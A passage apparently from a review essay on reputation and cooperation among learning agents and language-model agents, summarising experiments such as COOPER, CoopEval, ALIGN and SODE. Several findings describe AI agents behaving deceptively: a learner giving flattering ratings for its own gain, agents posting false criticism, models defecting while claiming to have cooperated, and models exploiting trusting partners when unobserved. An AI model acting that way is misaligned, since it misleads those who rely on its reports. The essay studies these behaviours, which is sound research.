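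When observers form their opinions independently, even free checks can't keep both cheats and second-order free riders out of a population. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) considers a single newcomer in an established population and shows that its payoff changes linearly with how often it cooperates. So the newcomer does best by always cooperating if cooperation raises its payoff, and by always defecting if it doesn't. It gains nothing extra by choosing carefully whom to help. Keeping out both groups therefore requires observers' opinions to be correlated, for example through a shared record.

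### Agents that learn from rewards

Learning agents might discover for themselves that a good reputation is worth having, but this is hard because the reward for an honest check arrives late and from somebody else. The seller pays 1 now, a buyer rates it, another agent reads the rating, and only then does the seller receive help. *The Reciprocity Gradient* calls this the "influence attribution problem". A program that learns only from its own actions and rewards struggles to work out which earlier action brought the help, and often settles on doing the same thing with every partner.

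Researchers have usually given learning agents some help. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Anastassacos and colleagues trained agents in a donation game with public reputations in 2021. Cooperation did not emerge from scratch, but it did when they added either a minority of agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward for strategies that would do well against a copy of themselves. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) lists other aids from earlier work, including building in an aversion to inequality, rewarding agents for influencing others, and letting agents give each other gifts.

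*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) claims the first evidence of a reputation system emerging among learning agents. Three agents took turns playing the prisoner's dilemma in pairs while the third watched. They learned to treat a partner according to how it had treated someone else, even if they had never played that partner before. But the training gave agents varying degrees of concern for one another's payoffs, so it did not start from pure self-interest.

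### COOPER

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method designed to work without fixed rules or extra rewards. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, and the scores have no set meaning. The agent first revises its scores after hearing those of its neighbours, then decides whether to cooperate with its partner. After the game, it revises its score for that partner based on their last two encounters. The payoffs of the game train all these steps together, so the agent learns how to rate others while it learns how to use the ratings.

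Most of the experiments used ten agents in a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. In this game, δq must be at least 0.6 to meet the threshold, compared with 0.2 in the data market, so cooperation is harder to sustain. Agents played with random partners and used the network only to pass on scores. Song and colleagues tried fully connected networks, small-world networks, and scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have most of the links.

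When all the agents learned together, COOPER cooperated more than two baselines on each kind of network. PPO, a standard learning method given the same information, ended in defection. LR2, a method that multiplies an agent's payoffs by a factor that grows with its own reputation, also did worse. Song and colleagues point out that this factor is flawed because it penalizes generosity more when an agent's reputation is better. An agent that helps a defector loses 0.3, which the factor reduces to 0.15 if the agent's reputation is neutral but leaves at 0.3 if its reputation is perfect.

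The table shows how often COOPER agents cooperated on scale-free networks.

| Number of agents | Starting scores | Gossip | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Truthful | 73% |
| 10 | −1 | Truthful | 56% |
| 10 | Random | Truthful | 48% |
| 10 | 1 | Truthful | 38% |
| 10 | 0 | Agents may manipulate it | 47% |
| 30 | 0 | Truthful | 40% |
| 60 | 0 | Truthful | 34% |

Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation fell in larger groups because gossip had further to travel, about three links on average among 60 agents compared with one and a half among ten. The larger groups may also have had too little practice, because they trained for the same number of steps and any two agents met less often.

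Truthful gossip is the most important feature the designers built in. Cooperation dropped noticeably without gossip, and it never emerged when the scores weren't linked to an agent's own encounters, because the agents could then rely only on one another's opinions. The 47% with manipulated gossip is therefore more informative about real markets than the 73%.

Song and colleagues also placed a single COOPER agent among nine fixed agents that defect unless a partner's score exceeds 0.5. The learner cooperated until the others did too. Its good ratings of them spread through the network, so they began to cooperate with one another. In a mixed group, the learner cooperated slightly less with agents that help everyone, but still enough to keep gossip from turning the others against it.

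In fully connected groups, however, a strange rule emerged. Agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had just defected against. In Song and colleagues' simplified version, an agent lowers its partner's score by 1 when it cooperates itself, raises the score by 1 when it defects, and cooperates whenever the score is above −0.3. Two such agents cooperate every other round and earn an average of 0.1 per round.

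Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. In their example, an agent that defects once and then returns to the rule earns the same total as before. But this kind of cooperation, which can arise in training, offers no protection against a partner that always defects. Under the simplified rule, each agent's next move depends only on its own last move, so such a partner receives 0.5 every other round. It earns 0.25 a round on average, two and a half times as much as a partner that follows the rule.

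### The Reciprocity Gradient

*The Reciprocity Gradient* addresses the attribution problem with a learner that watches what the other agents do and how they rate one another, and fits a model of each agent. The learner can then calculate how a slightly larger contribution now would change its next rating, how that rating would change what a later partner gives, and so on through all the agents in between. It does the same for the ratings it gives to others. Its only reward is the payoffs of the game.

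In the main experiment, agents could contribute any amount between 0 and 1 and give any rating between 0 and 1. The learner faced one opponent that always defects and another that gives more when its own reputation and its partner's are better. It reached 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation, the same as when it could see the opponents' actual rules. TD3, a general-purpose learning method, and LR2 both learned to give almost nothing to anyone. This experiment used LR2's published code, which adds a bonus for reputation instead of multiplying payoffs, so LR2's failure in both studies doesn't come from a single formula.

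To do this well, the learner had to earn good ratings and also give good ratings to the generous opponent, so that the opponent would stay generous. Giving ratings for this purpose is closer to flattery than to honest reporting. Such a learner chooses ratings for its own benefit, so they may be accurate only when accuracy helps it.

In a variation of the experiment, each agent served every other agent only once, so the learner could not profit from return favours. Its payoff fell to 79% of the reference. It still chose carefully whom to help, but it gave everybody the same rating, so later partners could learn nothing from its ratings. Informative ratings are a shared good, like checking, and this learner stopped supplying them once they no longer benefited it. A public marketplace with thousands of strangers is closer to this variation than to the main experiment.

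The method also worked in larger groups of 5 to 30 agents, where a learner facing opponents that used stern judging reached 93% to 95% of the reference payoff. But the opponents' rules were fixed, and smooth enough for the learner to use in its calculations. The experiments show that one capable agent can learn to do well in an existing reputation system, but not whether a population of such learners would develop or maintain one.

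The results also suggest that simple populations are weak tests of learning methods. In most of the classical populations, including many that follow the leading eight, a learner's best policy is to treat every partner alike, and all the methods found that policy. Their performance differed only in populations where the learner had to tell partners apart.

### Fixed agents in an adaptive population

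Agents that never change strategy can also affect how an adaptive population behaves. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) summarises two models in which adaptive agents represent people and artificial agents keep a fixed strategy. In the first, which Pires published with Fernando Santos in 2024, everyone sees the same public reputations. Artificial agents increased cooperation only if they helped partners in good standing and refused the rest. Those that helped everybody encouraged the adaptive agents to defect, and those that always defected could eliminate cooperation.

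Agents that help everyone can do harm, because honesty is profitable in the data market only while at least 44% of agents follow the reputation rule. If 50 out of 100 agents follow it, adding 20 that help everyone lowers the share to 42%, and cheating becomes profitable. An agent that helps everyone gives others no more incentive to be honest than one that helps nobody, because both treat honest agents and cheats alike.

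In the first model, the benefit of artificial agents that reward and punish also depended on their reputation among people: a fixed bad reputation undermined it, while a fixed good one could increase it.

In the second model, people form private opinions and often can't tell whether a refusal was cheating or a justified punishment, so agents that discriminate have reputations close to those of agents that always defect. Artificial agents that discriminate widen the gap between the two groups' reputations. They take part in more interactions than people do, and the model assumes that people judge them by their actions, not their intentions, so people get clearer evidence about everyone who deals with these artificial agents. Pires plans user studies to find out which rules people actually apply to artificial agents.

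### What the modeller decides in advance

A simulation can only compare the strategies it includes. Suppose that an exploiter in Han and colleagues' model returned to cooperating for good after the truster caught it. Tit-for-tat forgives a partner that starts cooperating again, so this reformed exploiter would earn about 49 over 50 rounds, even after the deduction for finding out when the truster had begun to retaliate. The original exploiter earns 10, and trusters earn 46 with each other. The conclusion that checking one round in four is enough to deter exploitation thus depends on an exploiter that never reforms. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the trust threshold and checking rate in advance and that more complex deceivers still need study.

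Learning agents find strategies that nobody programmed, as COOPER's odd rule shows, but their designers still choose the payoffs, what each agent can see and whether gossip is truthful. Simulations are most useful when researchers change one of these choices and hold the rest fixed, because they can then see how much it affects the outcome. Simulations can also disprove claims that cooperation is impossible under certain conditions.

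*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides 20 test environments for this kind of comparison. A user can keep an environment's payoffs fixed and change what the agents learn from, for example their own payoff alone or the whole group's. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on every combination.

The environments also have trust built into them. Each agent has an immediate level of trust in another and a slower-moving reputation that averages over past conduct, and bad behaviour counts three times as much as good. If each failure cancelled three successes, a seller would need to succeed more than 75% of the time to gain trust. An honest seller that fails 20% of the time would slowly gain trust, while an equally honest one that fails 30% of the time would lose it. The three-to-one ratio therefore affects epistemic trust as well as moral trust, and a study that uses these environments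 inherits it as an assumption.

Pant and Yu tie some of their assumptions to real cases by calibrating four environments to historical relationships between firms or developers. They report validation scores from 82% for the Renault-Nissan alliance to 98% for the Samsung-Sony joint venture that made LCD panels. These scores show that the model can reproduce relationships whose course was already known. A harder test would be to set the parameters and then predict a relationship that wasn't used to choose them.

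## Experiments on whether language-model agents respond to reputation

When a reputation system meets the cooperation threshold and enough of an agent's partners reward good standing, the agent maximizes its payoff by being honest. A language model can work this out from a description of the rules. But in recent experiments, models that could learn about one another's past conduct cooperated almost always in some settings and less than half the time in others, although honesty could have been the better strategy in both.

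### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

In CoopEval, the widest comparison, Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels.

The models played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 2. In the public goods game, each of three players can put one unit into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who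 decides whether to share the proceeds.

In the reputation versions, each agent met a new, randomly chosen partner every round. It saw what the partner had done in the last three rounds and knew that later partners would see its own action. A fuller version of the record also showed what the partner's own partners had done earlier. Under the game's rules, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so δ was 0.8. To reduce the role of luck, Tewolde and colleagues instead ran 15 rounds every time and weighted each round in the average by the chance of reaching it.

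They compared this with repeated play against the same partner, and with mediators and contracts. A mediator acts for every agent that delegates its move. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so that nobody who delegates is exploited. A contract attaches payments to actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract that gives each cooperator 2 from its partner makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on the proposals.

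The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| | No mechanism | Reputation, short record | Reputation, fuller record | Repeated play | Mediators | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
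| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With no mechanism to encourage cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it cooperated only about a fifth of the time. Reputation increased cooperation, but less than any other mechanism did.

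Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned more. The average for repeated play rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and mediators and contracts reached about 1. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, because agents whose partners constantly change have no fixed payoff against any one model. The study therefore does not show whether competition between models would also have raised cooperation under reputation.

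### What the averages measure

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, every cooperative move adds the same amount to the group's total, so the scores are also rates of cooperation. Under the short record, agents cooperated in about 41% of moves in the prisoner's dilemma and 17% in the public goods game.

In the trust game, if the first player invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. The average is 10 either way, so the score of 0.67 means that the first player invested about two thirds of the time, but it doesn't measure how often the second player shared. Without the trust game, the average for reputation falls to 0.21 with the short record and 0.16 with the fuller one.

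The scores also do not follow the incentives. If every partner refuses to cooperate with an agent whose record shows a defection in the last three rounds, the agent's total loss from the punishment at δ = 0.8 is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 times its loss in a single round. The next table compares that total loss with the gain from defecting once.

| | Gain from one defection | Cost of three rounds of punishment | Score with the short record |
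|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.95 | 0.41 |
| Public goods | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 1 | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| Trust game (second player) | 10 | 11.7 | 0.67 |

Reputation brought no improvement in the traveler's dilemma, even though an agent there had by far the most to lose relative to what it could gain by defecting. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game had the same ratio of potential loss to gain, yet cooperation was more than twice as common in the prisoner's dilemma. Part of the reason is probably that the other two games are harder. The traveler's dilemma has four actions instead of two, the public goods game has a third player, and several models also defected early in both games when they faced the same partners throughout. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma was easier because it is simple or because it is common in training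 data.

### Why cooperation fell short of the threshold

The prisoner's dilemma allows the most direct comparison with theory. With b = 2, c = 1, δ = 0.8 and every partner seeing the record (q = 1), δqb is 1.6, which exceeds the cost of 1. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that their settings can sustain full cooperation in all four games. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

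One likely reason for the shortfall is that too few agents rewarded good conduct. With these payoffs, agents gain from honesty only if at least 62.5% of partners follow the reputation rule. If the six models were equally common, four of them would have to follow it. Partners can also follow the rule imperfectly, as long as they are at least 62.5 percentage points more likely to help an agent with a good record than one with a bad record. For example, if they help known defectors 10% of the time, they have to help known cooperators at least 72.5% of the time.

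The models usually retaliated against defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They rewarded cooperation less reliably, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

This comparison is imperfect because all agents start together, so they meet partners without a history only in the first round. By the second round, an agent may have met a defector and become more cautious. A partner that cooperated last time may also have defected in one of the two rounds before that. A better test would introduce newcomers throughout the game, so that agents met partners with and without a history in the same round.

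The earnings of the individual models also suggest that honesty was poorly rewarded. The two Gemini versions performed best overall under the other mechanisms, but with the short record they earned the least, at 0.28 and 0.20 on the same scale, compared with 0.40 for Qwen3-30B. In the opening round of the public goods game, every model except the two Geminis withheld its contribution at least half the time. The reasoning version of Gemini then earned 1.01 per round, barely more than the 1.00 it would have earned if every model had defected, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.22. Some of this difference may be due to which partners each model met. Still, a model that learned from these results would be unlikely to become more honest.

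The agents also had no common rule for judging past defections, so each read the record and decided for itself what they meant. The short record gives little help in telling cheating from justified refusals to cooperate. The fuller record provides that information, and Tewolde and colleagues' proof that self-interested agents would carry out the necessary punishments depends on it. Yet in every game, agents cooperated less when they had the fuller record.

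The format of the fuller record may be the cause. It nests one history inside another, so a partner's entry can include what its last opponent did before they met, and what that opponent's opponent did before that. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that either the additional information or the way they worded it did more harm than good. They leave to later work a version that states which actions count as good or bad, which would show whether the models failed to agree on a rule or would not follow one.

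Uncertainty about strangers is another possible cause. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2, which was also one of the players, classify the agents' reasons for their decisions. Under reputation, agents mentioned doubt about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their explanations, a higher rate than under any other mechanism. A signed contract removes most of this doubt because an agent can see from the payments alone which action is best. Agents occasionally said they were repaying a partner's conduct in kind in repeated play, but never under reputation.

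Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with the short record fell as the chance of another round rose, from 54% at a chance of 0.7 to 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. This seems to contradict the theory, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. With the fuller record the pattern was less regular, with cooperation at 47%, 36% and 41% for the same three chances.

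Part of the decline may come from how the averages are weighted. The first round makes up about 30% of the weighted average at δ = 0.7 but only a little over 10% at δ = 0.9. If agents cooperated in 90% of first-round moves and 25% of later ones at both values of δ, the weighted average would still drop from about 45% to 33%. Cooperation rates for each round would show how much of the decline came from changes in behavior.

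Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times and warn that individual results may not be statistically significant. The gap between reputation and the other mechanisms is more reliable than the differences between record lengths or between individual models.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

A second experiment found far more cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the record of actions with gossip, in a system they call ALIGN. Their agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to return the favour. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Later donors could read all the messages before deciding whom to help.

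The researchers instructed every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and to care only about its own payoff. In the main version, they also told agents that the game had no end and that future payoffs were discounted by 1% per round. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
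| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. With gossip, the two groups cooperated at similar average rates, 87% and 85%. They differed when cooperation was not in an agent's interest. Without gossip, the reasoning models never cooperated, while two of the chat models sometimes did. When the agents knew how many rounds they would play, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, but some chat models still cooperated at high rates.

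In theory, a self-interested agent should defect in every round of a game with a known last round, for the same reasons that apply to tit-for-tat. The reasoning models therefore behaved roughly like an agent that cooperates only for the sake of future payoffs. They also generally cooperated more when Zhu and colleagues gave future payoffs greater weight. This counts against the simple view that reasoning makes models less cooperative.

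Cooperation varied widely between runs for Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, however, agents within the same group earned similar amounts. The most likely explanation is that some groups settled on cooperation and others on defection, as expected when both are equilibria. An operator who saw full cooperation in a single test could therefore see cooperation fail in the next run.

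The game was also short. The reported scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, even though the agents believed the game would continue indefinitely. A few early cooperative moves therefore had a large effect on the results, and a slow decline in cooperation would not have had time to appear.

### Dishonest gossip

The agents could lie in their gossip, and Zhu and colleagues tested several kinds of abuse. They first added an agent that always defected and posted nothing. The other agents helped it less as complaints about it accumulated. They then added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the public messages with their own experience and discounted false criticism.

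In another version, donors could report on their own conduct. The stronger reasoning models were mostly honest and cooperative, whereas weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated, which lowered their own earnings. These results are encouraging for a marketplace with reviews, but a dishonest seller might create many more fake accounts than the two attackers tested.

The wording of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a signal of 0 or 1 without explaining what the numbers meant, cooperation dropped sharply. Explaining that 1 was positive and 0 negative restored it only partly for several models. Under the simple threshold, the next partner needs only a truthful 1 or 0. Language models seem to cooperate more when they read a sentence such as "this donor refused to help", perhaps because it also indicates how the writer expects others to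 respond.

Most models praised cooperation, but when a donor defected, the reasoning models usually criticised the donor, while the chat models usually posted a neutral comment. A neutral comment still raises observability by informing the next partner, but it does less to establish that a defector deserves to be refused help.

Zhu and colleagues found that gossip also raised earnings in a simulated market similar to the data market. Sellers chose between high and low quality, and each buyer could refuse to trade. Each buyer posted a public message after the round, so sellers knew that later buyers would read about the quality they chose.

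### A partner's record and one's own

An agent can respond to reputation by treating a partner according to the partner's record, and by behaving better because others will see its own record. Reputation gives an agent a reason to be honest only if agents do both. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured the two responses separately.

Jung and colleagues gave language models a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In each trial, the model saw a stranger's public score, from −5 to 5, and a short history that matched it. In half of the trials, they told the model that future opponents would see its choice, which would raise or lower its own score by 1. In the other half, they said the choice was anonymous.

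They tested three small reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and two small models trained to follow instructions (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B).

| Increase in cooperation | Reasoning models | Instruction-following models |
|---|---|---|
| When the partner's score was high instead of low | 53 points | 37 points |
| When the model's own choice was public instead of anonymous | 12 points | 4 points |

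Both groups responded far more to the partner's reputation than to the chance to improve their own. A purely self-interested agent should do the opposite. In an anonymous one-round game, defecting yields more whatever the partner has done before, so the partner's score is irrelevant. But if the agent's own choices are recorded publicly, cooperating could at least bring a later reward.

The strong response to a partner's score therefore looks more like a learned habit of treating good people well than a calculation of future payoffs. The one exception was that the reasoning models, when their choices were anonymous, sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a 4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so won't affect the models' own reputation.

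The measured effect of being observed may be too low, because no later round took place and the model had to imagine future opponents while playing a game described as a single round. An agent that had seen partners refuse a cheat might protect its own record more carefully. Jung and colleagues also report that, with no score, the reasoning group cooperated 60% of the time and the other group 20%, but their trial set contained only 10 such trials, compared with 1,000 other trials.

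### Why the results differ

Earlier experiments left more room for cooperation unrelated to self-interest. Vallinder and Hughes studied a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), one of the first tests of reputation with language models. According to Tewolde and colleagues, each model played only against copies of itself, and agents saw only the latest round of their partner and of the partners before it. Zhu and colleagues add that the game had a fixed end, so a self-interested agent had no reason to cooperate. Any cooperation must have come from something else, such as habit or a failure to reason backwards from the last round. In Zhu and colleagues' own games with a known end, some chat models still cooperated, but the reasoning models mostly did not.

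Zhu and colleagues point out that the groups in RepuNet, a reputation system that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, included altruistic agents from the start. Such a study can show that reputation helps cooperative agents find or protect one another, but not that it would make selfish agents honest.

The two larger experiments of 2026 avoid these problems, but their results still differ. With reputation, agents cooperated 41% of the time in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma and about 86% of the time, on average, in ALIGN's donation game. The composition of the groups is probably a major reason. When all the agents in a group run on the same model, they are likely to make the same decision about whether to reward good standing, so the share that follows this rule is often close to 0% or 100%. CoopEval mixed models that behaved differently, as an open market would, and in a mixed group a few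 persistent defectors can make the other agents suspicious.

The studies also gave their agents different instructions. Tewolde and colleagues asked agents to get the highest total score and mentioned that a visible action might influence later partners. Zhu and colleagues told agents to be far-sighted, warned donors that a permanent message about them might affect how others treated them, and had agents reflect on each decision. In some versions they also explained how to find an equilibrium, but they report that this helped only some weaker models and was not the main cause of cooperation.

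Jung and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. In repeated play, the reminder widened the gap between the model's cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B, whose cooperation did not depend sensibly on the partner with or without it. Jung and colleagues did not test the reminder on reputation, but the result suggests that some of ALIGN's success comes from its far-sighted prompt.

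The experiments also differed in the form of the record. CoopEval's agents had to interpret lists of actions and payoffs, while ALIGN's could read a plain statement that another agent had behaved badly. Future payoffs carried different weights too, with δ at 0.8 in one experiment and a discount factor of 0.99 in the other.

The effect of group size is harder to assess. Among the learning agents in COOPER, cooperation fell in larger groups, possibly because gossip took longer to spread. That explanation does not apply to either language-model experiment, because every partner could see the relevant record or messages immediately. But larger groups would give each agent more messages to read, which could affect cooperation if models handle long histories badly.

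Jung and colleagues also show that adding cooperative agents to a group can make some models cooperate more and others less. They put two agents instructed to keep cooperating in a group with three agents that had no such instructions. The agents played ten-round matches in which none could identify a past partner. Compared with groups that had no instructed cooperators, the other three agents cooperated about 9 percentage points more often when they were reasoning models, but about 10 points less often when they were instruction-following models. A marketplace that plans to encourage honesty by running its own cooperative agents should therefore test them with the models its customers use.

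### Reputational value or habit

A buyer in the data market has reason to care why a seller is honest. A seller that checks addresses out of habit will do so even when nobody is watching, but its owner can remove the habit with a new prompt. If a seller is honest only for the sake of its reputation, it will cheat as soon as the reputation record stops working, though a better record can make it honest again.

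The evidence suggests that agents cooperate partly for reputation and partly for other reasons, in a mix that depends on the model. In ALIGN, GPT-4o mini cooperated 36% of the time without any gossip, so reputation can't have been the reason. The reasoning models there cooperated when gossip could benefit them and mostly stopped when the game had a known end, which is consistent with pursuing reputational value. In Jung and colleagues' trials, however, even small reasoning models treated strangers with good scores well when the models had nothing to gain from it.

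The models' explanations are only limited evidence of why they cooperate or defect. In CoopEval, models most often justified their choices by their own payoff and by what other rational players would do. In ALIGN, cooperative agents wrote about building a good reputation, while uncooperative ones focused on the immediate cost. But these stated reasons may not be what led to the decisions. In one CoopEval response, Gemini identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs alone, despite the neutral labels. A model that recognises a repeated game with a fixed end may defect because it has learned that answer from textbooks, without working out what its reputation is worth in that particular game.

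A more decisive experiment would vary, in small steps, the probability that the next partner sees the agent's record. Suppose that b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, as in CoopEval, and all the partners are simple programs that help agents in good standing and refuse known cheats. The experimenter explains this rule to the model so that it doesn't have to guess how strangers will react. Cooperating then benefits the agent only if the probability is at least 62.5%. A model that cooperates for the sake of its reputation should mostly defect at 50% and mostly cooperate at 75%, while a model that cooperates from habit should behave about the same at both.

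The experimenter could then halve the cost of cooperating, which lowers the critical probability to about 31%. If the model's behaviour now changes near 31% instead of 62.5%, the model is probably responding to the payoffs and not to a familiar description. Showing the partner's record in every trial would hold constant any habit of rewarding good partners, so that habit could not explain the change. Jung and colleagues compared only public and anonymous conditions, and Zhu and colleagues compared only gossip and no gossip, so neither experiment can show the probability at which behaviour changes.

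The test would be most informative on recent models. Even the newest models in CoopEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from 2025. If the contrast in ALIGN between chat and reasoning models continues, later models will follow incentives more closely, and honesty in a marketplace will depend less on the models' default behavior and more on whether the marketplace's records reward honesty.

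## Language-model agents on networks and as judges of one another

In most of the experiments above, agents met new partners at random. Agents that keep the same neighbours can respond to one another's conduct without a reputation system, and in theory the shape of the network then affects how much cooperation survives.

### One game, two networks

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this theory on 1,229 people. They put 625 of them on a square lattice, where everyone has four neighbours, and 604 on an uneven network, where people have between 2 and 16. In each round, a player chose whether to cooperate or defect with all neighbours at once. For each cooperating neighbour, the player's payoff was 7 for cooperating or 10 for defecting. Defecting neighbours added nothing. The game lasted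 51 rounds, but the players did not know when it would end. In a control version of 59 rounds, the researchers shuffled everyone's neighbours each round.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in place of people. They kept the same payoffs, networks and sequence of shuffles. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own earnings, and the prompt called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

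Nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families played on the lattice. Their cooperation rates differed widely, and Qwen3-32B cooperated most. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human data, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the other tests. The table shows the players' average cooperation rate, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

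| | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Lattice, shuffled neighbours | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven network, shuffled neighbours | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

With fixed neighbours, cooperation among people fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to about 30%. Cooperation among the Llama agents declined similarly at first. The researchers selected this model because it behaved like people on the lattice, so the similarity there is weak evidence about language models in general.

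### Why the shape of the network made little difference

With fixed neighbours, cooperation rates on the two networks differed by only about four percentage points among people and two among the Llama agents. Earlier simulations had predicted much more cooperation, especially on the uneven network. In those models, hubs can earn more because they play more games, so their neighbours copy them. Honest hubs then do better than dishonest ones, as with the joined stars described earlier, and cooperation should spread outwards from them.

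The prediction failed for people because they did not copy their successful neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed players their neighbours' earnings, but found no effect on what players did next. Players were more likely to cooperate if they had cooperated in the previous round, and more likely still if many of their neighbours had too. Someone who responds to the share of cooperating neighbours behaves much the same with 4 neighbours as with 16, so a hub has no special influence. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this result from people's behaviour in an earlier lattice experiment.

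The Llama agents' averages were similar to people's, but the agents followed a different rule. On the lattice, their probability of cooperating again after having cooperated differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. Their results are therefore a second case in which an uneven network did not help cooperation, but they don't show that language models are unaffected by it for the same reason as people.

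The agents on the lattice were also nearly interchangeable. Their individual cooperation rates over 51 rounds had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, and chance alone would produce 6.4 if 625 identical agents each cooperated at random in 29% of rounds. Among people the standard deviation was 17 points, so some people were much more reliable than others. A reputation record helps a buyer choose between sellers only if the sellers differ. If all the sellers run on the same model and prompt, their records may still discourage cheating but give the buyer little help in choosing.

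Neither version of the experiment included a reputation system. A Llama agent saw only its neighbours' last moves and earnings, so it could not tell a neighbour that had cooperated forty times from one that had cooperated once. It also had to treat all its neighbours alike, so an agent on the lattice could not withhold cooperation from one defector without also withholding it from three cooperators. The prompt described the neighbours as human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this substantially affected the agents' behaviour, so the agents might treat other programs differently.

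### Fixed and changing neighbours

Fixed neighbours also make direct reciprocity possible, and people cooperated about eight points more with them than with shuffled ones. Some of that difference may come from experience, because the same people played one version after the other. The Llama agents cooperated five points more with fixed neighbours on the lattice but five points less on the uneven network.

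*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar contrast with other open-source models. People cooperated considerably more with fixed partners than with changing ones, while most models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more with changing partners. A model that cooperates just as much with partners it won't meet again is not responding to the threat of retaliation.

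*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) reaches the conclusion in its title. It builds on work with human players on a ring, each with two, four or six neighbours, in which cooperation became established whenever b/c exceeded the number of neighbours. This rule may therefore hold for people in some settings, but a marketplace designer has no good reason to expect the same of language-model agents.

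### When agents can drop a partner

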